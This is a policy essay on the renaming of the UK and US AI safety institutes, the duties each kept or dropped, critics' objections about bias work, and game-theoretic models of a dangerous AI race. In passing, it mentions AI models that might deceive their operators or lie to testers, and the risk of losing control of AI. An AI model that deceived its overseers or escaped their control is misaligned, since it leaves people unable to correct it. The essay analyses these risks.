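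But AISI's tests had looked much the same since at least April 2024, and Labour had been in office since that July. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung were still writing of "the safety of advanced AI" and looking forward to a law that would put their institute on a statutory footing. Kyle mentioned no such law in any of the four documents. Even if the old name had always been inaccurate, that does not explain why he changed it in the week of the Paris summit.

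These causes could easily all have contributed, since one decision could reassure Washington, appeal to investors and describe the laboratory's work more accurately. The four documents give only the official reasons, and do not record who first proposed the name or when. The date would be the most useful missing fact, because if the proposal came before the American election of November 2024, Trump's return to office could not have prompted it, though it might still have affected when Kyle chose to announce the name.

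## The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute kept its name for almost four months after Kyle renamed its British counterpart. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the core of its testing work, dropped several duties unrelated to weapons or hacking, and added others related to trade and competition. The centre became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", but its duties barely changed.

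### A name that nearly kept "safety"

Five days before Lutnick's announcement, officials were planning a different name, according to two people familiar with the plan who were cited in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. The institute had been expecting changes since Trump took office. It had narrowly escaped major cuts earlier in the year, and the administration had left it out of the Paris summit.

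Lutnick did not explain in his statement why "safety" was dropped from the name. "Leadership" was dropped too, although the administration favours that word. If the draft was accurate, officials had decided to keep most of the institute's tasks before they settled on its name, and in late May some of them were still willing to include "safety" in it. The removal of the word is therefore better evidence of how the administration wanted to present the centre than of what it wanted the staff to do.

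The heading of Lutnick's statement calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". He refers to security throughout the text but uses "safety" only in the old institute's name. Unlike Kyle, who had put "security" in his institute's name, Lutnick put "innovation" in the name and made security part of the centre's duties.

### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

The old institute's duties came mainly from the Commerce Department's announcement of November 2023 and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that its vision centred on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. The table compares these descriptions with the six duties that the department published in June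 2025. "New" means only that the earlier descriptions do not include the duty.

| Duty | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Required by Biden's memorandum | Listed as examples of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
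| Tests for models that act maliciously on their own | Required by Biden's memorandum | Not listed | Dropped |
| Guidance for industry | Safety, security and testing | Measuring and improving security | Kept for security |
| Ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Listed | Not listed | Dropped |
| Tests for bias, discrimination and privacy | "As appropriate" | Not listed | Dropped |
| Assessment of foreign models | Not listed | Abilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | New |
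| Opposition to foreign regulation | Not listed | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules | New |
| "Dominance" of international standards | Not listed | Ensure it, with other NIST staff | New |

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". That is a fair description of the testing. Biden had made the old institute industry's main contact in the government in 2024, and CAISI kept that role. Companies still took part voluntarily. Lutnick, like Biden, gave it only the unclassified tests. Under Biden's memorandum, the Energy Department and the NSA built the classified ones, which may be why Lutnick's examples don't include nuclear weapons.

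Lutnick's word "demonstrable" could matter more than any single item in the table. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by giving it flawed software, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a model two generations away will deceive its operators. If CAISI's staff read the word strictly, they would study a danger only after some model had displayed it, and would lose part of the early warning that testing is supposed to provide. But Lutnick introduced his three examples with "such as", so other risks can qualify, and a model that lied to its testers would presumably have demonstrated one. CAISI can therefore test for loss of control, though its listed duties don't require it.

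The purpose of the institute's contacts with other governments changed with the renaming. Biden's officials wanted the institute to work out common methods with those governments, while Lutnick also wanted CAISI to defend American companies against their rules. Nextgov called the international focus new, but it also reported that the old institute had talked to allied governments about giving companies a level playing field. The old institute had also chaired the network of safety institutes.

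CAISI's scientific work could conflict with its job of representing American interests. For example, European officials might propose that developers test whether their models can help people make viruses. If CAISI's biologists think the test is a good one, they should say so, but they might have to argue on behalf of American interests that it is a burden. The centre's independence in practice has to be judged from its later tests and publications.

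### Continuity or a change of priorities

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the announcement as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His statement appears in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's published response. He took the focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from both domestic and foreign models as a sign that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". He thought lawmakers still needed to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority".

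Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School disagreed a month later. Carvao (2025) wrote that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities towards AI development", though it might look like "bureaucratic housekeeping". He saw a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasises "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that puts "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". He treated the wording as evidence of this change because "language is never neutral" and people's descriptions of an institution reflect what they think it is for.

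Much of this disagreement arises because Carson was looking at the institute's tasks and Carvao at its purpose. A scientist who tests whether a model can help make a nerve agent does the same work whether the minister wants to protect the public or reassure customers. The purpose starts to matter when the result is bad and the company wants to release the model anyway.

The table supports Carson on the tests for weapons and hacking, and the AI Action Plan soon gave CAISI more of this work. Carson also had a practical reason to stress continuity, because his group wanted Congress to fund the centre and Republicans would be more likely to vote for an office that their own president had adopted. That does not make him wrong, but the phrase "core mission" is accurate only if watermarking and bias were never part of the core, and Kelly had put watermarking near the centre of her plans.

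Carvao is right that the new duties reflect different priorities, since the decision to assign a testing laboratory to fight foreign regulation must have been deliberate. The phrase "above all" is harder to defend, because a government that cared only about speed could have closed the institute in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and not tested American models at all.

Funding would have been a better guide to priorities than the name or the list. Axios suggested this in May 2025, noting that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget. MacKenzie pointed out that the same proposal would maintain funding for AI research. A president can cut an agency's budget and spare one of its programmes, so both can be true, but neither figure is specific to CAISI.

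### "Under the guise of national security"

Lutnick's statement seemed to reject national security as a justification while also relying on it. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards", and he then told its staff to look for risks to national security.

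Lutnick gave no examples, so it is unclear which regulations he meant. Biden's reporting requirement for the largest AI models fits best, since it rested on a national defence law. But Trump had revoked Biden's order four months earlier, and the US AI Safety Institute had no power to restrict anyone. Lutnick may also have meant Biden's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, which restricted companies in the name of security but had little to do with the institute. His department had said three weeks earlier that it would repeal that rule.

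"Censorship" probably refers to work on bias and disinformation. In Paris, Vance had complained about censorship, and a later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies alongside an order against models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The complaint has some basis, because Biden included discrimination and bias in a memorandum on national security. Someone who distrusts such work could think he had stretched the term "national security" to cover it.

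On this interpretation, Lutnick was consistent. He objected to officials using national security as a cover for other aims, but kept dangers that almost everyone accepts as security matters, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, within the institute's remit. Kyle had made a similar distinction in February when he excluded bias and freedom of speech from the UK institute's work.

The charge of censorship describes the institute poorly. Measuring a model's bias does not stop anyone from speaking, and the institute's published test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not covered bias. By saying "guise", Lutnick also implied that the earlier officials were insincere, yet he kept many of their tests for the same stated reason. He offered no way to tell a real security concern from a pretext, unless he meant "demonstrable" as the standard. Without such a standard, a company that dislikes a future CAISI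 finding could cite his statement against the department.

### "Super Intelligence"

Trump changed the vocabulary again on 29 September 2026 with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He had used the name at the United Nations the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then ran an online poll. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Also on 29 September, leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on controls for their models, according to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026).

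The order requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. The rule covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

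Trump defined Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The term therefore covers a program that recommends films. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) repeats the legal definition with "[Super]" in place of "artificial". Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition, which could narrow the term.

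Before Trump's order, the AI industry already used "superintelligence", usually to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. This is the system people most worry about losing control of. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He meant the hypothetical system, but a ban using the definition in Trump's order would cover spam filters.

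Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to keep the narrower meaning and use "SI" only for models that reach or come close to that level. Governor Gavin Newsom has told California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Officials can still warn colleagues about superintelligence in the older sense, but they now need another phrase or a footnote to do so.

The White House justified the new term by citing the technology's promise, but Trump has since added a caution. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He had also called people "the enemy" if they still say "artificial intelligence".

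Agencies have adopted the term at different speeds. The U.S. Department of Commerce had retitled NIST's page on the subject by the day after the order. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Inside the Suits found that the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and had become "SI.gov" by the end of the month. The White House applied the new term retroactively in its fact sheet on the order, which referred to the Biden administration's "SI policies". But Giella found that half of the 12 Energy Department projects in an announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names.

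### From CAISI to CAISSI

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre was officially using the new name by 24 November 2026, when it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers measuring how much models help people with harmful tasks.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the six duties that Lutnick announced in June 2025, in the same order and almost word for word. The only differences are that "AI" has become "SI" throughout and that the centre now works on standards with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The second change may reflect an internal reorganisation or just an edit for length. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons are still the examples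 of demonstrable risks, and the tests are still voluntary. Older publications keep "AI" and "CAISI" in their titles, which the order allows.

The centre's new name includes a word that many people associate with catastrophe, but its duties in that area did not change. Its staff neither gained nor lost any task concerning systems that surpass human abilities.

The new vocabulary could complicate CAISSI's work on standards. It is supposed to ensure American dominance of "international SI standards", but the existing international standards are about AI. Wiley warned that federal terms might diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to need both terms, because "SI" and "AI" will not always cover the same systems. American delegates will probably have to translate between the two terms,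 since Trump's order does not bind foreign standards bodies.

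## The objection that harms to the public were dropped

The renamed institutes kept most of their tests for weapons and hacking. Some critics object that this focus on "security" protects the state, while nobody protects the person whom a biased program turns down for a job. These critics are mostly consumer, privacy and civil rights groups, and many worry more about harms that are already happening than about catastrophe. The British government replied that it had assigned such harms to other parts of government, which is a better answer for some harms than for others.

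### The critics' case

On the day Kyle renamed AISI, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias from its work. The government had promised to tackle "a whole range of harms to people and society" through AISI, and he was unsure whether anyone would now do so. He also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Kyle had made the same argument about public trust to justify testing AI for weapons risks.

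Birtwistle pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the best-known Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because a program treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. But AISI tests frontier models, so even under its old remit it probably would not have examined a tax office's risk-scoring program. The scandal is a strong reason to have someone check the software officials use, but a weaker reason for AISI to do it.

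Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, feared that if the government lost interest in which data models are trained on, the biggest internet platforms would make those choices alone.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was worried about AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and did not mention bias. She saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that adversaries can extract sensitive data from a model trained on it, and that frontier models have security weaknesses that are hard to patch. If officials tested such systems only superficially and gave them a "clean chit", the armed forces might come to rely on them too early. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

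Kyle had described the partnership more narrowly, and AISI does not certify any system as safe. Still, a minister or company could present a good test result as approval, and the agreement with Anthropic had just brought Kyle's department closer to industry. Khlaaf's warning criticises the institute on security grounds, so not all these critics can be described as willing to give up some security for fairness.

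They might not welcome a return to the hazard frame either. In October 2026 the AI Now Institute described one of its directors as pushing a debate on AI rules "away from abstract risk" and towards harms that companies already cause.

American groups objected mainly to the AI Action Plan. S.T.O.P. (2025), a New York privacy and civil rights group, warned that shielding companies from regulation would increase discrimination in employment and housing. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, Public Citizen accused the White House of dismantling consumer and civil rights protections. These objections concern the enforcement of laws more than the testing of models.

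### What officials removed

In Britain, Kyle ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) reported that he had also excluded disinformation spread by AI. That exclusion does not appear in any of his department's announcements, although an institute that avoids free speech issues will probably avoid most work on disinformation too.

In the United States, the changes began with the old institute's research partners, a consortium of more than 280 organisations. NIST told scientists in the partnership to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, linked such changes that April to Trump's directive against "ideological bias" and noted that NIST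 had long guarded its reputation as apolitical.

In October 2026 NIST listed eleven kinds of expertise it wanted from members. The list included governance, explainability and security vulnerabilities, but did not restore safety, responsible AI or fairness. A member could still study whether a hiring program rejects too many women and call the work "evaluation", but a laboratory that specialises in fairness now has to apply under another heading.

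NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and announced six task groups. One will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, which could cover many harms to the public. Another, which has "Bias Effects" in its name, will look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. It will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. This closely fits the critics' description, because the group's goals include protecting analysts from misinformation but not protecting voters from it.

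But the consortium's work on weapons had also lapsed. NIST said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, and wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to resume "in earnest" only in August 2026.

The amended agreements limit members' public statements about the consortium to one approved text, and NIST asks members to submit op-eds for clearance. Some limits are reasonable, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as an endorsement. But these rules also restrict what the people most likely to know which projects ended can say.

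The AI Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative AI does, so officials may have meant that guide.

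A year after the plan, NIST had not finished the revision. In the summer of 2026, the online version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still listed fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy systems. NIST also still advised organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risks. The White House had not asked NIST to remove bias, so NIST could follow the instruction and still keep fairness on the list.

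### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on the day the plan came out. In it, he named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) among the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into models. He also called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" (Michigan Public, 2025).

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Russell Vought, the White House budget director, explained how to apply them that December. Under the rules that Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out, every seller must provide four things:

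- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, its data or the whole system, which often includes known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency can also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one essay for a tax cut and another against it, then check whether the two essays are equally thorough. Agencies can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach. The rules do not bind national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the budget director extends them.

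Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that sellers evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get weak scrutiny. Both points are fair. Vought does not require an independent test. Agencies have to amend old contracts only "to the extent practicable", although they should do so before extending them.

The Trump administration still treats bias as a concern, but its officials worry mainly about chatbots that favour left-wing views, whereas Biden's worried mainly about programs that treat people worse because of their race or sex. The two concerns overlap when a model distorts facts about a group. But a lending program that rejects too many Black applicants may produce no statements of opinion, so a test for ideology would not detect its bias.

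### Where each harm went

Defenders of the narrower remits argue that existing regulators already deal with harms to the public. The table lists the main bodies and laws that covered five such harms in 2025 and 2026.

| Harm | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Equality and Human Rights Commission, under the Equality Act 2010; Information Commissioner, under data protection law | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under the Civil Rights Act; bank regulators, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
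| Misinformation | Ofcom, the communications regulator, under the Online Safety Act 2023, but only where the content is illegal | No general regulator; Federal Trade Commission for deceptive business practices, under the FTC Act |
| Surveillance | Information Commissioner, under the Data Protection Act 2018 | Mainly the courts, under the Fourth Amendment, and states with privacy laws |
| Child safety | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act; AISI for research on abuse images | Federal Trade Commission, under the Take It Down Act 2025; Justice Department, under criminal law |
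| Job loss | No regulator; employers must consult staff before large redundancies, under a 1992 act | No regulator; large employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, under a 1988 act |

American law still prohibits discrimination, but the federal government has stopped enforcing it in cases of "disparate impact", in which a rule harms one group more than another without anyone intending it. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give these cases the lowest priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints. Most bias in AI is of this kind. For example, a program trained on a company's past hiring may learn to mark down people with career breaks, and so reject more women, although nobody told it to. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for their own lawyers and find out for themselves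 how the program works.

Banking shows why having a regulator is not enough. OCC (2026), a framework from the agency that supervises national banks, sets out how examiners should assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. But in July 2025 the agency had told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact.

The British reply is stronger, because the Equality Act still forbids indirect discrimination, the British equivalent, although Parliament did loosen the limits on fully automated decisions in 2025. Kyle (2025) had named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which offered projects up to £400,000, as one place for work on bias. The challenge was useful, but it opened in October 2023, before AISI existed, so it can't be where AISI's work on bias went.

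**Misinformation.** Ofcom can act on some false content, such as foreign interference and lies meant to cause serious harm, but most false claims are legal. In the United States, the Trump administration ended much of the federal work on misinformation. It disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February 2025 and closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation in April. These decisions were separate from the institute's renaming, but they left fewer bodies that could take over its work on misinformation.

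**Surveillance.** Neither institute's founding description listed surveillance, so the new names did not remove it. The critics still have a point, because governments do much of the surveillance themselves, and an institute that works closely with police and intelligence agencies is badly placed to object. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the federal board that reviews the privacy effects of counterterrorism programmes, which left it without a quorum.

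**Child safety** received more attention after the shift, so officials had not lost interest in every harm to the public. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that British ministers, besides setting up AISI's team on abuse images, planned to make it a crime to own AI tools designed to produce such images. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

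Neither institute had been in charge of dealing with job losses. The AI Action Plan proposed that the Labor Department study AI's effects on employment. Redundancy laws slow layoffs but do not stop an employer from replacing staff with AI.

### Measurement and free speech

Kyle's and Lutnick's announcements both imply another defence, that a testing body should stick to what it can demonstrate. But Vought's memo undermines the idea that bias is too subjective to test, since he invites agencies to ask for measurements of bias on political topics, where people disagree most.

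A better version of this defence is that a small state laboratory should begin with the tests that only it can do. A university can test a public chatbot for bias with a few thousand questions and no security clearance, but very few outsiders are allowed to work with secrets about nerve agents. This is a good reason to put weapons first, though not to exclude bias altogether, because AISI sometimes gets a model before its release and outside researchers usually get it only afterwards. Ayesha Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* made the opposite complaint, that AISI was still too concerned with risk and should have promoted good uses of AI.

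Some conservatives feared that work on bias and misinformation would become a way of policing speech. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for messages between the US institute's staff and its research partners that contained the word "misinformation". The request is evidence of suspicion, not of censorship, and the institute had no power to make a company change its model. But a company that wants officials' goodwill might train its model to avoid statements they dislike, and a court could not easily review that because there would be no order to challenge. This danger is real for work on misinformation, where an official has to decide what is true, but much smaller for a test of whether a program treats equally qualified applicants equally.

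The same fear applies at least as strongly to Executive Order 14319, because a company that ignores it can lose federal contracts. Brookings thought the policy sounded like top-down censorship. The order's defenders can reply that the government is a customer and may choose what it buys, and that a company can give federal users different settings from everyone else. That is a reasonable answer if companies keep the versions separate, but if they adjust a single model for all users, the president's view of neutrality will reach the public too.

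### Evidence that would decide between "dropped" and "moved"

Responsibility for a harm has moved only if another body has taken over the work and has the staff and legal powers to do it. In Britain, the best evidence that work on bias has moved would be a body other than AISI that tests frontier models for bias before release, but Kyle did not name one. Budgets and staff lists from before and after February 2025 would also show whether AISI's researchers on social harms went elsewhere, continued their work under another heading, or stopped it.

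In the United States, the number of cases that federal regulators bring over discriminatory software matters more than the wording of any mission statement. If they now bring almost none, the government has in practice stopped acting against that harm, even though the Civil Rights Act still forbids such discrimination. The revised NIST framework will be a less important test of whether the government has dropped the issue. If NIST deletes the passages on diversity but keeps those on harmful bias, the White House will have removed terms it disliked and left the advice mostly intact. If NIST also deletes the passages on bias, federal officials will have gone beyond what the AI Action Plan asked for.

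## The objection that a race for dominance makes catastrophe more likely

People who worry most about catastrophe object to the race itself. They think governments that treat advanced AI as a contest push developers to skip precautions. In their view, a country could win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. Some of them still want democracies to stay ahead, so the two sides are less clearly divided than in the dispute over bias.

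### Reactions to Paris

In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris summit, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He warned that terrorists or criminals could use AI to make weapons and that powerful systems could act on their own. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the risks. But his first point was that democracies must lead in AI, so he shared one of Vance's main aims while rejecting Vance's view of regulation.

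Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that the Paris AI summit had missed its chance, and that AI poses "major risks in a time horizon" that requires leaders to take them much more seriously (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Days earlier, he had warned that a frantic race between technology companies could do harm (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025).

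Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. He was commenting on a leaked draft, but the final text was the same. A year later in New Delhi, he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", Fortune (2026) reported.

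Some of these critics welcomed the refusals to sign. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had urged countries to reject the declaration, according to CSIS. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained that the text did not address security threats, which was close to the British government's explanation for not signing (Davies 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who had worked at AISI, thought the draft was mostly platitudes and that Britain should "strongly consider" staying out if the Americans did, according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

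Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A commentary in Tech Policy Press also described them as far-fetched and called it regrettable that the United States and Britain had not signed, since their signatures would have helped to push such worries aside. To refute this view, the critics need an argument that racing is dangerous, not just alarm. The best-known version of that argument predates the summit by more than a decade.

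### A model of the race

The argument starts from the belief that whoever builds the first very powerful AI will gain an enormous advantage. Precautions take time, so a careful team may lose to a careless one. Each team therefore trims its precautions a little, its rivals do the same in response, and they all end up taking risks that none of them wanted.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this into a mathematical model with four parts:

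- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety effort** runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI will work without causing a disaster.
- **The winning rule** subtracts safety effort from capability. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only its safety effort matters after that.
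- **Enmity** measures how much a team minds losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity.

Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.5, its only rival has 1.1, both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety effort of 0.6, its score is 0.9. The rival can beat that score by cutting its safety effort to just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success and an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. So the rival cuts its safety effort and wins, and the chance of disaster is about 80%.

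The leader can prevent this only by taking less care itself. If it lowers its safety effort to 0.5, its score rises to 1.0, and the rival would have to cut its own safety effort below 0.1 to win. Losing is now worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the rival, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader. In general, the winner's safety effort equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Lead | Winner's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
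|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

The leader is equally skilled in every row. It takes less care only because the rival is closer.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a lead of 0.4 would be enough for total safety. The risk rises with the number of competitors. When μ equals the enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

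Most surprisingly, with two teams, the same 67% risk falls to 50% if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners. This result is awkward for the US government, which has told CAISI to compare American models with foreign ones. Such comparisons help officials plan, but in this model of the race, public knowledge of a narrow lead increases the risk.

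### The assumptions behind it

The result depends heavily on how much more the winner gets than the losers. If the second company to build a powerful AI could still earn most of the profits, or the second country could still defend itself, a team would risk much less by being careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, racing is less worthwhile, and it is also less dangerous provided that the racers believe them.

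Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that every precaution slows a team down. Some do, such as a month of testing before release. But Raimondo and Kratsios both argued that people adopt AI they trust, and a precaution that wins customers may pay for itself. In Armstrong's model, luck determines capability, so teams cannot invest to improve it. The model also has no later rounds in which a team could learn from a small accident, and no government that can set a minimum safety effort for everyone, which would stop teams from undercutting each other below that level.

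*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of such a rule on three companies that each choose how much computing power to use to make their models more capable. In the model, competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that limited all three equally would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. One company slowing down alone would have much less effect, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

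Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate an argument and are not a forecast. The benefit of delay also depends on safety researchers learning steadily. If they learned little, slowing down could increase the danger, because people would live with risky systems for longer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified AI race. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is some evidence that racing encourages unsafe development, although players in a game do not face the consequences that a laboratory or government would.

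### The reply from a secure lead

The best reply to the critics is in the first row of the table. A leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. The loser's precautions do not make the winner's system safer, so if the United States slowed down and China built the first very powerful AI, American care would not have reduced the danger from that system.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of that lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. He also argued that the United States could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but add another argument for it, that safety researchers may need very capable models, both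 to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

In the scenario Gan used, a system of independent safety assessments, which Gan represents as a 12-month pause, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Outside estimates put the American lead over China at three to seven months, which is too short to cover that pause. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed race, so the leader would have to stop just when it was closest to winning.

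The lead must also last. Spies could end it by stealing model weights, or the lead could grow quickly if AI systems speed up AI research, as many supporters of racing expect. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger.

In the model, a team's incentive to cut corners depends on its distance from the next-best team, wherever that team is. Two American companies that are level with each other therefore still have a reason to cut corners, even if every Chinese company is a year behind. A national lead leaves time for safety only if something stops the American companies from using that time to race one another. The reply is therefore a much better argument for combining chip controls with a common domestic rule than for removing domestic rules.

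Finally, the leader has to be willing to use its lead for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has "shown little concern" for whether superintelligence would be aligned. That is slightly unfair, since the administration's action plan proposed research on AI control, and the administration briefly restricted an American model in June 2026. But Executive Order 14179 sets no threshold for when a lead is large enough to use this way.

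Aschenbrenner assumed that China would neither attack while it was losing nor refuse American terms afterwards, but Rendall and his co-authors doubt both assumptions. They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and argue that a US government fully committed to racing would be unlikely to have loosened its chip controls. If they are right, an American sprint could start a race with China. The 2026 experiment gives another reason for caution, because people who fell behind took more risks, whereas a rival that is far behind in the 2013 model gives up.

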